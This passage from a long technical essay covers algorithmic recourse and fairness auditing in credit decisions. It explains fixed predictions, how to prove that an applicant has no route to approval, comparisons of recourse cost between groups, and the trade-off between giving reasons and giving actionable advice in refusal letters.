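The advice is about income, the factor that counted in the applicant's favour. It is accurate, because the lender would have approved the same person on $100,000, so checking the explanation against the model would find nothing wrong. An auditor can make a protected attribute appear in an ordinary counterfactual explanation by lowering the penalty for changing it, but no choice of penalty will make it appear in a recourse explanation.

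Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that recourse actions do not reflect the principal reasons for a prediction. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) goes further, warning that explanations that look for the easiest change might conceal that a decision depended on race and mislead people into thinking they could control the outcome. The paper adds that someone looking for principal reasons may want to highlight exactly the features that are hard or impossible to change. A lender that sends only recourse explanations therefore loses much of the adverse action notice's value against discrimination.

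### With another route, without one, and through a proxy

In the example, the applicant can get approved another way, so a letter that describes only that way leaves out B and gives no sign that the lender uses group membership. An auditor would need letters from both groups to notice that their income targets differ by $40,000.

If the applicant has no other route, the search finds nothing and the prediction is fixed. Suppose nobody can realistically raise their income by more than $15,000. Then the prediction is fixed for everyone outside the favoured group who earns less than $85,000, but within the favoured group only for those who earn less than $45,000. The applicant on $80,000 now gets no advice, which is at least a visible sign that something other than income is an obstacle.

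The immutable factor can also affect the decision through a proxy that people can change. Suppose the lender drops B and gives two points for living in certain districts, where most of the favoured group live. The advice might now be to move house. If the proxy is length of employment, a woman who recently returned to work might be advised to stay in her job for two more years. In both cases the explanation identifies the input that causes the harm, but presents it as something for the applicant to change and does not connect it with race or sex.

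*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that suggests how an auditor might find that connection. The researchers trained two classifiers to recognise black or blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They trained one only on pictures in which all the black-haired people were men and all the blond people were women. Their recourse software then altered faces until each classifier changed its answer. The alterations changed the person's apparent gender significantly more often with the classifier trained on the skewed pictures, although the task concerned only hair.

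A similar search on a hiring model might shift towards the favoured group's traits and so reveal what the model had learned, but only if the search is allowed to change those traits. If a company holds them fixed to give useful advice, the results will not show this shift.

### Fixed predictions

Cheon and colleagues show how a fixed prediction can arise without anyone intending it. In their invented data, a lender knows only whether applicants are 60 or over and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings.

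| 60 or over | Savings of $60,000 or more | Did not repay | Repaid | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 | 10 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 10 | 30 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 20 | 10 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 10 | Refuse |

The model picks the more common outcome in each row, which is the most accurate choice on these data. A younger applicant without savings can save up and get a loan, but an older applicant who saves up moves from the third row to the fourth, where the lender refuses again. The model applies a rule against people over 60 that nobody wrote. A US lender could not lawfully use the model, because Regulation B does not let a scoring system count age against applicants who are 62 or over.

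A feature attribution would not make this clear to the applicant. The model approves a quarter of the people in the table. For someone in the third row, either version of SHAP divides the difference from that average equally between age and savings, giving each −0.125. A letter based on these scores would present low savings as just as important a reason as age, but saving more would not get the applicant approved. Cheon and colleagues call such explanations "reasons without recourse".

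Fixed predictions can also keep a lender from finding its mistakes. In the table, 20 of the 70 older applicants repaid. Once the lender refuses all older applicants, it collects no more repayment data on them and cannot discover that its rule has become wrong or was always too harsh.

*Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) cites an example of this outside lending, a model for allocating donated livers in the United Kingdom that excluded all young patients, however ill they were.

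But a fixed prediction is not always evidence of discrimination. The feature responsible may be one that cannot be changed but is not protected, such as a past loan default. Fixed predictions are also sometimes desirable. For example, people should not be able to get an abusive post past a filter by changing a few words.

### Proving that no route exists

To prove that a prediction is fixed, an auditor has to rule out every change the person could make. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, do this by listing every profile the person could reach, called the reachable set, and querying the model on each one. There are three possible answers:

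- Yes, if the model approves at least one reachable profile.
- No, if the list is complete and the model refuses every profile on it.
- No verdict, if the model refuses every profile checked so far but the list is incomplete.

For an applicant in the third row of the table, the reachable set consists of the third and fourth rows. Querying the model on both rows gives a refusal each time, which proves that the applicant's prediction is fixed.

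Real credit files have dozens of features, so the software builds the list of reachable profiles step by step. It finds the smallest permitted change, records the resulting profile, excludes it and searches again until no permitted change remains. To keep the work manageable, it splits the features into groups that can change independently of one another, searches each group separately and combines the results. The list depends on what people can change, not on the model, so an auditor can reuse it for every model a lender is considering. The auditor needs only black-box access to each model.

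Kothari and colleagues also prove that a model's error rate can be used as a shortcut to show that a refused applicant has a route to approval. Suppose 8% of the people in a dataset who repaid have profiles that the applicant could reach. A model that refused all of those profiles would wrongly refuse at least 8% of the people who repaid. If the model wrongly refuses only 5% of the people who repaid, it must approve at least one reachable profile, so the applicant has a route. The shortcut can establish only that a route exists, and it needs a dataset with many people similar to the applicant.

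An auditor cannot list every reachable profile when a feature varies continuously, as exact income does. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) instead takes a random sample of reachable profiles and estimates how often the model gives the desired result. If the model rejects all of 500 sampled profiles, the auditor can be 99% confident that it would approve fewer than 1% of the reachable ones. That is strong evidence that the applicant's chances are poor, but the sample may have missed a few profiles that the model would approve.

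These checks test one person at a time, so an audit of existing applicants could miss a problem that affects future ones. Lawless and colleagues instead search for regions, defined by a range for each feature, in which everyone has a fixed prediction. For the lender in the earlier example, with income rises limited to $15,000, one such region would be "not in the favoured group, income below $85,000", a description an auditor could present to a court.

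The method works for linear models. Nobody in a region has a route to approval exactly when a set of inequalities has no solution. By Farkas' lemma, this happens exactly when some weighted sum of the inequalities produces a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. The software searches for the largest such region together with the weights that prove the claim, and anyone can check the proof by computing the sum. When some features take only whole values, the software may need a separate proof for each combination of those values.

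The method needs the model and a description of the population, but no personal data. Lawless and colleagues used it on Pennsylvania's risk assessment tool for criminal sentencing, for which they had no public dataset.

### When a recourse tool finds nothing

If a recourse tool finds no change that would reverse a decision, that result can be evidence in an audit, but its strength depends on how the tool searches. Ustun and colleagues' software either finds the easiest feasible change or proves that none exists within the limits set for it. A lender that ran it for every refusal would learn that a prediction was fixed the first time the software found no options. Cheon and colleagues propose that companies then withhold the usual explanation and notify the model's developers or a regulator.

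Many other tools don't search exhaustively. Kothari and colleagues tested one of these tools, DiCE, a widely used program for generating counterfactuals, on home-equity credit data with an XGBoost model. They compared its answers with the complete reachable sets.

| DiCE's result | Share of refused applicants |
|---|---|
| Advice the person could follow | 15% |
| Advice that broke a limit on what people can change | 42% |
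| No advice, although a route existed | 21% |
| No advice, and no route existed | 22% |

An empty result from DiCE was therefore about as likely to be a failed search as a truly fixed prediction, so it only justifies a closer look. The impossible advice is more dangerous because nobody may notice it. Nearly three quarters of the people who received advice could not have followed it, and for some of them the advice concealed that their predictions were fixed.

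Once an auditor has proved that a person cannot change a prediction, they can look for the feature responsible. Ustun and colleagues do this by running the search twice, once with a suspect feature fixed and once with it free to change. In their experiment on 30,000 credit card customers, the obstacle was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults, so that an old default would eventually stop counting against a person.

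The same procedure works for a protected attribute. For the 60-year-old without savings, the search finds no route when age is fixed, but when age can change it finds the second row, a younger person with savings. The auditor can then run the flip test on that profile by changing only its age. This produces the fourth row, which the model refuses, and that is direct evidence of age discrimination.

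Age alone did not cause this applicant's refusal, because the model also refuses younger people without savings. But age did leave the applicant without recourse. Successful searches for recourse deserve less weight as evidence in a lender's defence, because the applicant who needed $20,000 more had recourse even though the lender was discriminating.

Fixed predictions may also be avoidable with little loss of accuracy. When Ustun and colleagues trained their models to use fewer inputs, accuracy barely changed, but some people no longer had any way to get approved because the models had dropped the features those people could change. Other models were almost as accurate and gave everyone a way to get approved. In a disparate-impact case, a complainant whose group has more fixed predictions could point to such a model as a less harmful alternative.

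### Who decides what a person can change

Every result so far depends on A(x), the set of permitted changes, which someone has to specify. Several kinds of limits determine which changes are permitted.

| Limit | Example | Advice that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature cannot change | Place of birth | Be born somewhere else |
| It can change in one direction only | A university degree | Give up your degree |
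| Values must fit together | One marital status at a time | Become single while staying married |
| One change brings another | A longer account history means being older | Add two years of history at your present age |

Limits that link several features are the easiest to overlook. A 58-year-old who follows advice to build two more years of account history will be 60 by the end, and under the savings model above, the lender would then refuse them however much they had saved. Barocas and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who raises their income by changing jobs also resets their length of employment and may be refused for that reason.

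Reasonable people can disagree about whether a feature is changeable. In their three experiments, Ustun and colleagues treated past late payments as fixed in one dataset and changeable in the other two. They treated the number of dependants as fixed in one dataset and changeable in another. In the German credit data, they treated owning a house as fixed but the number of years at the current home as changeable. One list of recourse options for a 28-year-old included having one more payment 60 to 89 days late, because the model gave points for it and the settings allowed the change.

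Marital status can change, but Ustun and colleagues hold it fixed because they think a lender should not treat it as something to act on. The software applies such a judgement only if someone encodes it completely. When Joshi and colleagues ran the earlier version of the method on credit card data, it suggested that one customer raise their latest payment from $80 to $6,010 and switch their marital status to "other". No other marital category changed, so the new profile apparently had two marital statuses at once. Ustun and colleagues' settings fix only "married" and "single", so the restriction probably did not cover "other".

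US credit law prohibits lenders from discriminating by marital status. Treating marital status as fixed in a recourse explanation avoids improperly suggesting that applicants marry or divorce, but it also hides any unlawful use of marital status from auditors.

Address is even harder to classify, because it is also a common proxy for race and few people can move just to get a loan. If a lender labels postcode as changeable, its software may recommend moving to a different district, which comes close to admitting redlining. The same model produces harmless-looking advice about income if the lender labels postcode as fixed. A lender thus has a reason to label embarrassing inputs as fixed, and can present this as consideration for the applicant. Barocas and colleagues observe that neither the law nor the technical proposals settle such choices, so companies are free to make them in their own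 interest.

The simplest remedy is to keep one list of fixed features for advice and another for audits. Explanations meant as advice should hold fixed whatever the applicant cannot or should not have to change. An audit should let the protected attributes and every suspected proxy vary, much as PreCoF deliberately allows unrealistic changes. An auditor who receives only recourse explanations should at least ask which features the company held fixed.

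To prove that predictions are fixed, Kothari and colleagues recommend using only limits that apply to everyone and that nobody could dispute. Adding limits can only shrink the set of profiles a person can reach, so a prediction that is fixed under the undisputed limits stays fixed when others are added. A company therefore cannot rebut the finding by arguing over which other limits apply. If the parties disagree, the auditor can keep only the limits that all of them accept and check whether the prediction is still fixed. A route that exists under these minimal limits may still be closed to a particular person, so the test can prove that a prediction is fixed but not that the person can change it.

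Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, measured how much personal limits on what people can change could affect recourse. They used artificial loan data based on the German credit dataset, in which people could in principle change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. When everyone could change all four, an exhaustive search found a realistic route to approval for 96% of refused people. This fell to 54% when each person could change only two features, and to 22% when each could change only one. Budde and colleagues chose these features at random instead of asking real applicants, so the figures show how sensitive recourse is to personal limits, not how many people face them. The search also rejected any new profile that was less common in the data than the person's present one, which explains part of the fall.

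One proposal is to ask people, before the search, which features they can change and how difficult each change would be. The first question matters more. When simulated applicants could rank the features but not rule any out, the search still found routes for 96%, but between 39% and 49% of people got a route that included the change they ranked hardest. If that change was impossible for them, they could not follow the route.

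Barocas and colleagues point out that tailored advice may require a lender to know about an applicant's health, family and plans, which many people would not want to share with a lender. Without this information, the lender relies on its general assumptions. In the income example, an applicant who cares for a sick parent may be unable to earn another $20,000. The lender's records would show that she had recourse, even though her group membership had left her with none.

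## Comparing the cost of recourse between groups

A recourse explanation may not reveal discrimination to the person who receives it, but an auditor who collects explanations from both groups may still find it. In the income example, the lender never mentions the bonus for the favoured group (B = 1) in its letters, but it tells refused applicants in that group to reach an income of $60,000 and other refused applicants to reach $100,000.

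Real letters are harder to compare, because one person's advice may be about debt and another's about length of employment. Auditors therefore reduce each explanation to a cost of recourse, a measure of the effort the person needs to reverse the decision, and compare these costs between groups.

### The mean cost and the share within a budget

*Equalizing Recourse Across Groups* (Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to formally define the usual measure. A refused applicant's cost is the distance from their profile to the nearest one that the model would approve. The gap between two groups is the difference between the mean costs for their refused members.

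A few people with very high costs can dominate a group's mean. Kavouras, Tsopelas and colleagues, in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, give an example with ten employees whom a model turns down for promotion, five from each of two racial groups. The mean cost is 2 in the first group and 2.2 in the second. The second group looks worse off by this measure only because one employee has a cost of 6, while the other four have costs of 2 or less. If nobody can realistically manage a cost above 2, 80% of the second group can get promoted, compared with 60% of the first.

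These percentages are the share of refused people who can reverse the decision within a budget, so the comparison also depends on the budget chosen. With a budget of 3, everyone in the first group can get promoted, and the second group again has the lower percentage. Kavouras and colleagues therefore also compare the groups at every budget and take the largest difference.

The share handles fixed predictions better than the mean does. A fixed prediction has no cost of recourse because the person has no way to reverse it, so a mean must either leave that person out or use an arbitrary high cost. Leaving such people out can make a group look better off, because its hardest cases are missing. Suppose again that nobody can raise their income by more than $15,000. Outside the favoured group, a mean that leaves them out would cover only refused applicants who already earn at least $85,000. The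 share would include the rest as people who cannot reverse the decision.

### How the disfavoured group can look better off

Both measures can identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. Suppose the refused applicants outside the favoured group all earn $80,000, and the refused members of the group all earn $20,000. The mean cost of reversing the decision is $20,000 for those outside the group and $40,000 for members. With a budget of $25,000, every refused applicant outside the group could reverse the decision, but no refused member could. By both measures, the lender appears harder on the favoured group, although its income threshold is $40,000 higher for everyone else.

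The error arises because the lender's rule determines which applicants each mean includes. The lender refuses only the poorest members of the favoured group, who are far from passing, but it refuses members of the disfavoured group with good incomes, who are close. A harsher rule adds more applicants who nearly passed to the disfavoured group's mean and can lower its mean cost.

The measure also misleads when the groups have the same incomes. If both groups' incomes are spread evenly between zero and $120,000, the mean cost is $50,000 outside the favoured group and $30,000 inside it. The gap is in the right direction but only half the size of the penalty.

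Comparing people with equal incomes removes the error.

| Income | Cost outside the favoured group | Cost inside it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| $80,000 | $20,000 | None, because the lender approves | $20,000 |

The second row shows why the comparison must include approved applicants. An auditor who looked only at refusals would find no member of the favoured group on $80,000.

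If B is an input, an auditor with query access can change it on each application and recalculate the cost of recourse, which extends the flip test from decisions to recourse. If the lender instead uses a proxy such as district, the auditor has to choose which inputs to match on. Matching on income and district would hide the gap that matching on income alone would expose, because the model treats people with identical inputs identically. The auditor should therefore match only on inputs that the lender can justify using.

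Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, propose a correction that needs no matching. They multiply a group's mean cost by its refusal rate, which averages the cost over all applicants, counting approved people as zero. If a lender refuses 1,000 people in one group and 100 in another of the same size, and the mean cost is the same, the first group's burden is ten times as large.

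The correction only partly solves the problem, because the result still depends on income differences between the groups as well as on the rule. If the mean cost is $20,000 for the disfavoured group and $40,000 for the other, the disfavoured group looks worse off only if the lender refuses it more than twice as often.

### Training a model to close the gap

A company could equalise the recourse costs in its letters by recommending harder changes to one group. Gupta and colleagues reject this because people could still find the easier changes themselves. The company has to change the model to equalise the real costs.

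The method trains a support vector machine, a classifier that separates approvals from refusals by a boundary, and penalises any gap between groups in refused applicants' mean distance to that boundary. Because the gap depends on which applicants the model refuses, the software updates the list of refusals after each training run and trains the model again, for ten training runs in total.

Tests of the penalty used three credit datasets and one on reoffending. With straight boundaries, the gap shrank by 52% to 90% on the training data but by only 0% to 29% on new cases. With curved boundaries, it shrank by 23% to 55% on new cases. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. A second method, for models that cannot include the penalty, uses LIME to estimate each person's distance to the boundary, then retrains the model with less weight on refused people who are far from it. This cut the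 gap on new cases by 14% to 100%, but accuracy fell by as much as 7%. These percentages are probably unstable, since each test used only about 200 people. In one case, the gap fell by 20% on the training data and 100% on new cases.

For a straight boundary, the measure also adds little to an ordinary comparison of scores. If the model refuses everyone whose score w·x + b is below zero, the distance is:

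r(x) = −(w·x + b) / ‖w‖

Everyone's shortfall is divided by the same number, so the gap in mean cost is the gap in the refused applicants' mean scores, rescaled. Comparing costs adds something to comparing scores only when some inputs can't change, or are harder to change for some people than for others. Gupta and colleagues set the cost of changing every input to one and put no limits on what people could change.

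Closing a gap can also leave everyone worse off. Barrainkua and colleagues measured "social burden", the cost of recourse averaged over everyone who deserved approval. In lending, this is the mean cost for refused applicants who would have repaid, multiplied by the share of all applicants who would have repaid that the lender refuses. They trained a small neural network on the Adult income data, treating a high predicted income as approval. They then adjusted it for equal opportunity, so that it approved equal shares of the men and women who actually had high incomes.

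| Model | Share of high earners approved, worse-off sex | Social burden, worse-off sex | Gap in burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 4.73 | 0.54 |
| Adjusted for equal opportunity | 0% | 24.46 | 13.98 |
| Trained to reduce burden | 55% | 2.59 | 0.33 |

The adjusted model achieved equality by approving almost no high earners of either sex. Its burden varied widely between runs, so 24.46 is only a rough figure. The model in the last row comes from Barrainkua and colleagues' own method, which gives people more weight in training if they deserved approval but would need a lot of effort to get it. It doesn't use protected attributes, and accuracy stayed at about 82%.

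When the comparison was between racial groups instead, the same method increased the gap in burden from 0.03 to 0.85, while the worst-off group's burden fell from 4.56 to 3.01. Every group was better off, but an auditor who looked only at the gap would have rated the new model worse. This is a good reason to report each group's cost as well as the difference. However, like equal opportunity, social burden is hard for a lender to calculate because it depends on whether refused applicants would have repaid.

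### Routes that work for one subgroup and not another

An auditor can't tell from a mean cost what people would have to do. Kavouras and colleagues' method, FACTS, tests the same action on comparable men and women and counts how many of each would get a favourable prediction. It first finds combinations of characteristics that are common among refused people of both sexes, such as being married and working full-time in a clerical job. It then takes possible actions from combinations that are common among people with favourable predictions. Each action costs everyone in the subgroup the same, so the comparison needs no cost function.

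On the Adult data, with a logistic regression model, changing to an executive job and working overtime would give 72% of the men in that clerical subgroup a favourable prediction. No action the software tried worked for as many as 70% of the women. Among salespeople aged 41 to 50, moving to an executive job worked for 40% of the men and 7% of the women. An average over all refused men and women could hide such differences.

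The results depend heavily on the share of people an action must work for to count as successful. FACTS ranked the salespeople as the most unfair subgroup when that share was 30%, and as perfectly fair when it was 70%, because no action worked for 70% of either sex. FACTS also examines thousands of subgroups, and the percentages suggest that this one contained fewer than 80 people of each sex. An auditor should therefore recheck the highest-ranked subgroups on new data before accusing anyone.

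Some of the actions would be unacceptable as advice. In one subgroup of unmarried white people in their forties, the software found bias against men because getting married would help 70% of the women, while no action would help as large a share of the men. This is useful evidence that the model relies on marital status, but it does little to show that women have an easier route to approval.

*FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on whether people could follow a route in practice. Its software links each person in a dataset to similar people whom they could resemble after a small, permitted change. A route to approval is a chain of such changes. The software then looks for a few approved profiles that as many of a group's refused people as possible can reach. It records the share of these people who have a route, the cost of recourse for the person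 with the furthest to go, and the number of profiles needed.

In the Adult experiment, which used an XGBoost model, the cost of covering three quarters of each sex was about the same, at 0.28 for women and 0.30 for men. Covering everyone took nine profiles at a cost of 0.93 for women, and twelve at a cost of 1.04 for men. Because race cannot change, the links divided each sex largely by race, and the Black subgroup had the highest cost among both women and men. Women's routes often required a different relationship status, while men's rarely did and depended more on education and occupation.

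The number of profiles is weak evidence of unfairness. The men's data split into five separate parts and the women's into three, and every part needs at least one profile, however easy its routes are. More seriously, the audit left out everyone who had no feasible route. If a model gave many Black women predictions they could not change, the audit would leave them out, and the women who remained might look well served. An auditor should report the share of each group with no route before comparing the cost of recourse for the rest.

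### When one change causes another

All these methods treat each input as if it could change without affecting the others, but someone who earns more will probably also save more. If both count in the person's favor, a raise of $10,000 may be enough where the software recommends $15,000. The size of this error can differ between groups, because one group may have to spend more of any raise on rent and so save less.

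von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, include these effects by calculating costs in a causal model. The model has an equation for each input, which determines its value from the inputs that cause it and a hidden personal factor. To test an action, the software follows the steps of Kusner and colleagues' causal test, but changes the chosen inputs instead of the protected attribute, and checks whether the classifier approves the result. The cost of recourse is the cost of the cheapest action that succeeds.

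The group version of their test compares mean costs among refused people, as Gupta and colleagues do. The individual version compares each person's cost with what it would have been if they had belonged to another group:

unfairness = max |r(v) − r(vₐ)|

Here r is the cost of recourse, v is the person, vₐ is the same person after the causal model changes their group to a, and the maximum covers every person and group. This applies the idea behind counterfactual fairness to the cost of recourse.

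A model can satisfy the group version and still badly violate the individual one. Suppose each person has a hidden coin toss, and the model approves people with heads in one group and people with tails in the other. It approves half of each group, and every refused person is equally far from approval, so the mean cost of recourse is the same in both groups. But everyone would have received the opposite decision in the other group.

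Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that recourse is individually fair if the model uses only inputs that the protected attribute does not influence and both groups can take the same actions at the same cost. They also compare several classifiers on artificial data in which the inputs influence one another.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap in distance | Gap in causal cost | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
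| Uses all inputs | 89.5% | 1.18 | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| Gupta and colleagues' method | 66.8% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Uses only uninfluenced inputs | 67.4% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Also uses the hidden factors | 89.6% | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0 |

The last classifier treats every individual fairly by this definition, yet its gap in causal cost is the largest in the table. It also uses hidden factors, which the researchers knew only because they had generated the data. A real lender would have to estimate these factors, relying on some assumptions it could not test. The third classifier does not use the hidden factors but loses about 22 percentage points of accuracy.

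An auditor has a similar problem, because the causal model must come from data and assumptions. When von Kügelgen and colleagues replaced the true model with estimates, the measured gaps were sometimes too small and sometimes too large. The errors were worst when they fitted straight lines to curved relationships.

They also applied the test to the Adult data, using a causal diagram from earlier research. For one married man under 38, the lowest-cost recourse if he were American was a professional degree, at a cost of 6.2. If he were foreign, it was self-employment for 92 hours a week, at a cost of 64.2. It is hard to tell whether this difference reflects the classifier or a mistaken causal model. Kavouras and colleagues consider the individual test impractical for this reason. The objection to imagining Nora as someone who is not Latina also applies to this test.

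### Do fair predictions bring fair recourse?

A lending rule can pass the usual tests of fair prediction and still require larger changes from refused people in one group than in another. In an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, two groups have the same average income, but incomes in one group vary twice as much. The lender approves everyone above the average. This rule passes the usual tests because it approves half of each group and makes no errors about who should get credit. But if incomes follow a bell curve, refused people in the more varied group need, on average, twice as large a raise to be approved as those in the other group.

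The rule requires the same income of everyone, so it does not cause this gap. Here a neutral rule makes one group look worse off, while in the example with B a discriminatory rule made the disfavoured group look better off. A gap in mean cost is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for discrimination by the model.

In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) studied the question on real data, using four credit datasets and the Adult data. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting model on each dataset, and compared three ways of preparing the training data to make predictions fairer. Reweighting gives some people more influence in training, uniform resampling balances the groups, and preferential resampling adds or removes people near the boundary between approval and refusal. Three search programs produced 3,357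 counterfactuals in total.

The fairness methods often made the predictions fairer. On Taiwanese credit card data, for instance, reweighting the logistic regression raised the equal-opportunity ratio between women and men from 0.73 to 0.91. But the average recourse gap rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121 with reweighting and to 0.0125 with uniform resampling. The differences between methods were statistically significant (p = 0.0016).

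They were also very small. The distance scale runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles at opposite extremes on every input. With 20 inputs, the increase from reweighting equals about a tenth of one input's full range. Cavus and Yardimci also count a gap as zero whenever it favours the disadvantaged group, so random variation alone would produce a positive average. Each comparison used at most 50 people per group, and the German data had only 14 in one group and 22 in the other. The study is reasonable evidence that fairer predictions don't automatically bring fairer recourse, but weak evidence that they make recourse substantially less fair.

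Cavus and Yardimci go too far in recommending preferential resampling on the grounds that it seemed to improve both kinds of fairness. The recourse improvements they cite were in the number of inputs changed and in how far past the pass mark the new profile was, and neither measure differed significantly between methods. On the Adult data, preferential resampling of the logistic regression raised women's approval rate from 32% of men's to 112%. But among people who really had high incomes, the model had approved women and men at nearly equal rates before resampling, and afterwards it approved women 1.77 times as often as men.

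### How software and cost functions affect the result

The choice of search program had a clearer effect in the same study. The What-If program, which recommends the profile of the most similar real person with a favourable prediction, produced significantly larger gaps. An evolutionary program called MOC, which can construct new profiles, brought the gaps in distance and in the number of changed inputs close to zero. Differences between the three types of model were not significant, though the result for distance was borderline (p = 0.058).

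The likely reason is that a small group has fewer approved members for the program to use as examples. If the nearest approved woman in the data earns $15,000 more than a refused applicant, What-If may recommend her income even though a raise of $5,000 would be enough. The gap then partly reflects how many women are in the dataset. A lender could also shrink its reported gap by switching to a different explanation program, without changing any lending decisions. Auditors should use a search that proves it has found the lowest-cost change, or at least run several programs and keep the lowest cost for each person.

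Every search in this study found a favourable profile. This probably reflects the limits on the search more than the models, since the researchers required only the protected attribute to stay fixed. With stricter limits, Kothari and colleagues found that 22% of refused applicants in the home-equity data had no route to approval.

The cost function can matter just as much. Barrainkua and colleagues compare earning $500 more a month with staying in stable employment for another two years, and no formula can determine which is harder for everyone. Even identical advice can be harder for some people to follow, since retaking a test is easier for a student who can pay for tutoring than for one who works evenings. Kavouras and colleagues warn that someone could also choose the costs to conceal bias.

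Some conclusions hold for any cost function. Under the rule with B, every income that gets an outsider approved would also get a member of the favoured group approved, but not the reverse. So if two people have the same income and can make the same changes at the same cost, the outsider's lowest-cost route to approval can never cost less than the favoured member's. An auditor who finds this pattern doesn't need to decide how many dollars equal a year of employment.

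### Equal recourse as a goal in its own right

Gupta and colleagues argue that recourse matters because it gives people some control over their lives, and that a system should not offer one group token recourse while discriminating covertly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also treat equal recourse as a separate kind of fairness. Tests of prediction sort people into those who deserve approval and those who don't, but do not measure how hard someone would have to work to move from the second category to the first.

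This is a good argument for measuring recourse, but a weaker one for making lenders equalise it. In the example with unequal variation in incomes, the lender could close the gap only by changing an accurate and uniform rule. It might have to approve people who would not repay, or refuse people who would. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that subsidies or tax breaks may sometimes be a better remedy than a different classifier. Where the model creates the gap, as with B, the problem is the unequal rule, and equalising the mean costs would not necessarily correct that rule. Reducing unnecessary costs for the worst-off group seems a better aim than equality alone, because a lender cannot meet it by making recourse harder for everyone else.

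Nobody yet knows how well any of these measures reflects the effort of real applicants. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) reports finding no public dataset of people who received recourse advice, and no lender that gives such advice in the form researchers assume. One standard reason for refusal is that the applicant has too many bank cards with high balances compared with their limits. This reason doesn't specify how many cards are too many or how far the balances would have to fall, so an auditor could not calculate a cost from it.

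## Telling people why, or telling them what to do

If a refusal letter says that an applicant has too many cards with high balances, they learn why they were refused but not how much would have to change for them to be approved. A recourse explanation gives them that target, but it can leave out the reason for the refusal. Wachter and colleagues hoped that a single counterfactual explanation could help people understand a decision, contest it and reverse it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Explanation Hacking* that it often can't do all three.

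### The 65-year-old applicant

In Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's example, a bank's model refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger, or had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more. They stipulate that age weighed most in the decision and that the age difference was the smallest change that would have reversed it. The explanation that cites age therefore gives the main reason for the refusal, but nobody can act on it. The applicant could act on the explanation that cites debt and income, but would not learn from it that age had counted at all.

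In the United States, whether the applicant sues could depend on which explanation they receive. The one about age would reveal a breach of Regulation B's protection for applicants aged 62 or over, while the one about debt would only give them financial targets.

People may also want to contest the facts. Neither explanation is designed for that, because an applicant needs to see the values the bank recorded to find an error. The debt explanation might help by accident, since someone who owes only $10,000 would realise that the bank had the wrong figure.

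### The case for putting advice first

Most technical work has focused on the third aim. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos report more than 350 published algorithms for generating counterfactuals, many of them designed for recourse.

*From Explanation to Recommendation* (Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, 2022) summarises a philosophical defence of this work that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano gave in 2020. People make long-term plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to take a better job, and the job to look after a family, so being refused the loan can disrupt far more than the purchase. A person who has recourse can expect to get the decision reversed in a range of circumstances, without relying on luck or an official's goodwill. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano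 think recourse is valuable because it protects people's ability to pursue such plans.

This is a good argument for models that leave people a way to get approved. It is a weaker argument for letters that contain only advice, because a letter cannot create a route that the model does not offer. Reasons can also help with planning, since, as Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out, people plan better if they know which possibilities are closed to them. If the 65-year-old learns that this bank counts age, they can apply to another lender right away. If they learn only about the debt, they may spend several years paying it off, and a model that takes off more points for each year of age would then require a larger change than the letter described.

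### The case for putting understanding first

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think explanations should aim first at understanding. They object to recourse explanations partly because these shift responsibility from the institution to the applicant. They imagine a fire that spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer broke the safety rules by using flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had lined their walls with fountains instead of furniture and books. The tenants could act on this in their next flat, but they would not learn that the developer had broken the rules. The debt explanation has a similar fault, because it assumes that the bank's model is fair.

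The comparison fits the 65-year-old's case because the bank did something wrong. It fits less well when a lender can justify its rule, such as refusing someone because of large debts. The reason and the advice are then the same, and the lender has no blame to escape. But an applicant who receives only advice cannot tell which kind of refusal theirs was.

Another objection is that advice depends on hidden assumptions. Telling a teacher that an engineer would have got the loan ignores the cost of retraining and any discrimination in hiring. Advice to pay off $50,000 leaves out how long that would take. Advice to cut inessential spending requires someone to decide whether donations to a church are essential. These problems are good grounds for improving the advice, or offering several options, but they don't show that explaining a decision matters more than giving advice.

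Giving reasons also involves assumptions. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want explanations to give the "core" reasons for a decision. They concede that the debt explanation is also true, but consider it peripheral. The moon's gravity slightly affects a falling apple, for instance, but someone who knew only about the moon would not understand why apples fall. Core reasons are difficult to find in a real model. In the example, age weighs most because Sullivan and Kasirzadeh stipulate that it does. With SHAP, the answer could depend on the comparison group and on how the software fills in unknown inputs. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they have no method for finding core reasons, and that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool.

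They also expect such explanations to reveal bias that works through proxies. This seems too optimistic, because a letter can correctly name a proxy without connecting it to a protected attribute.

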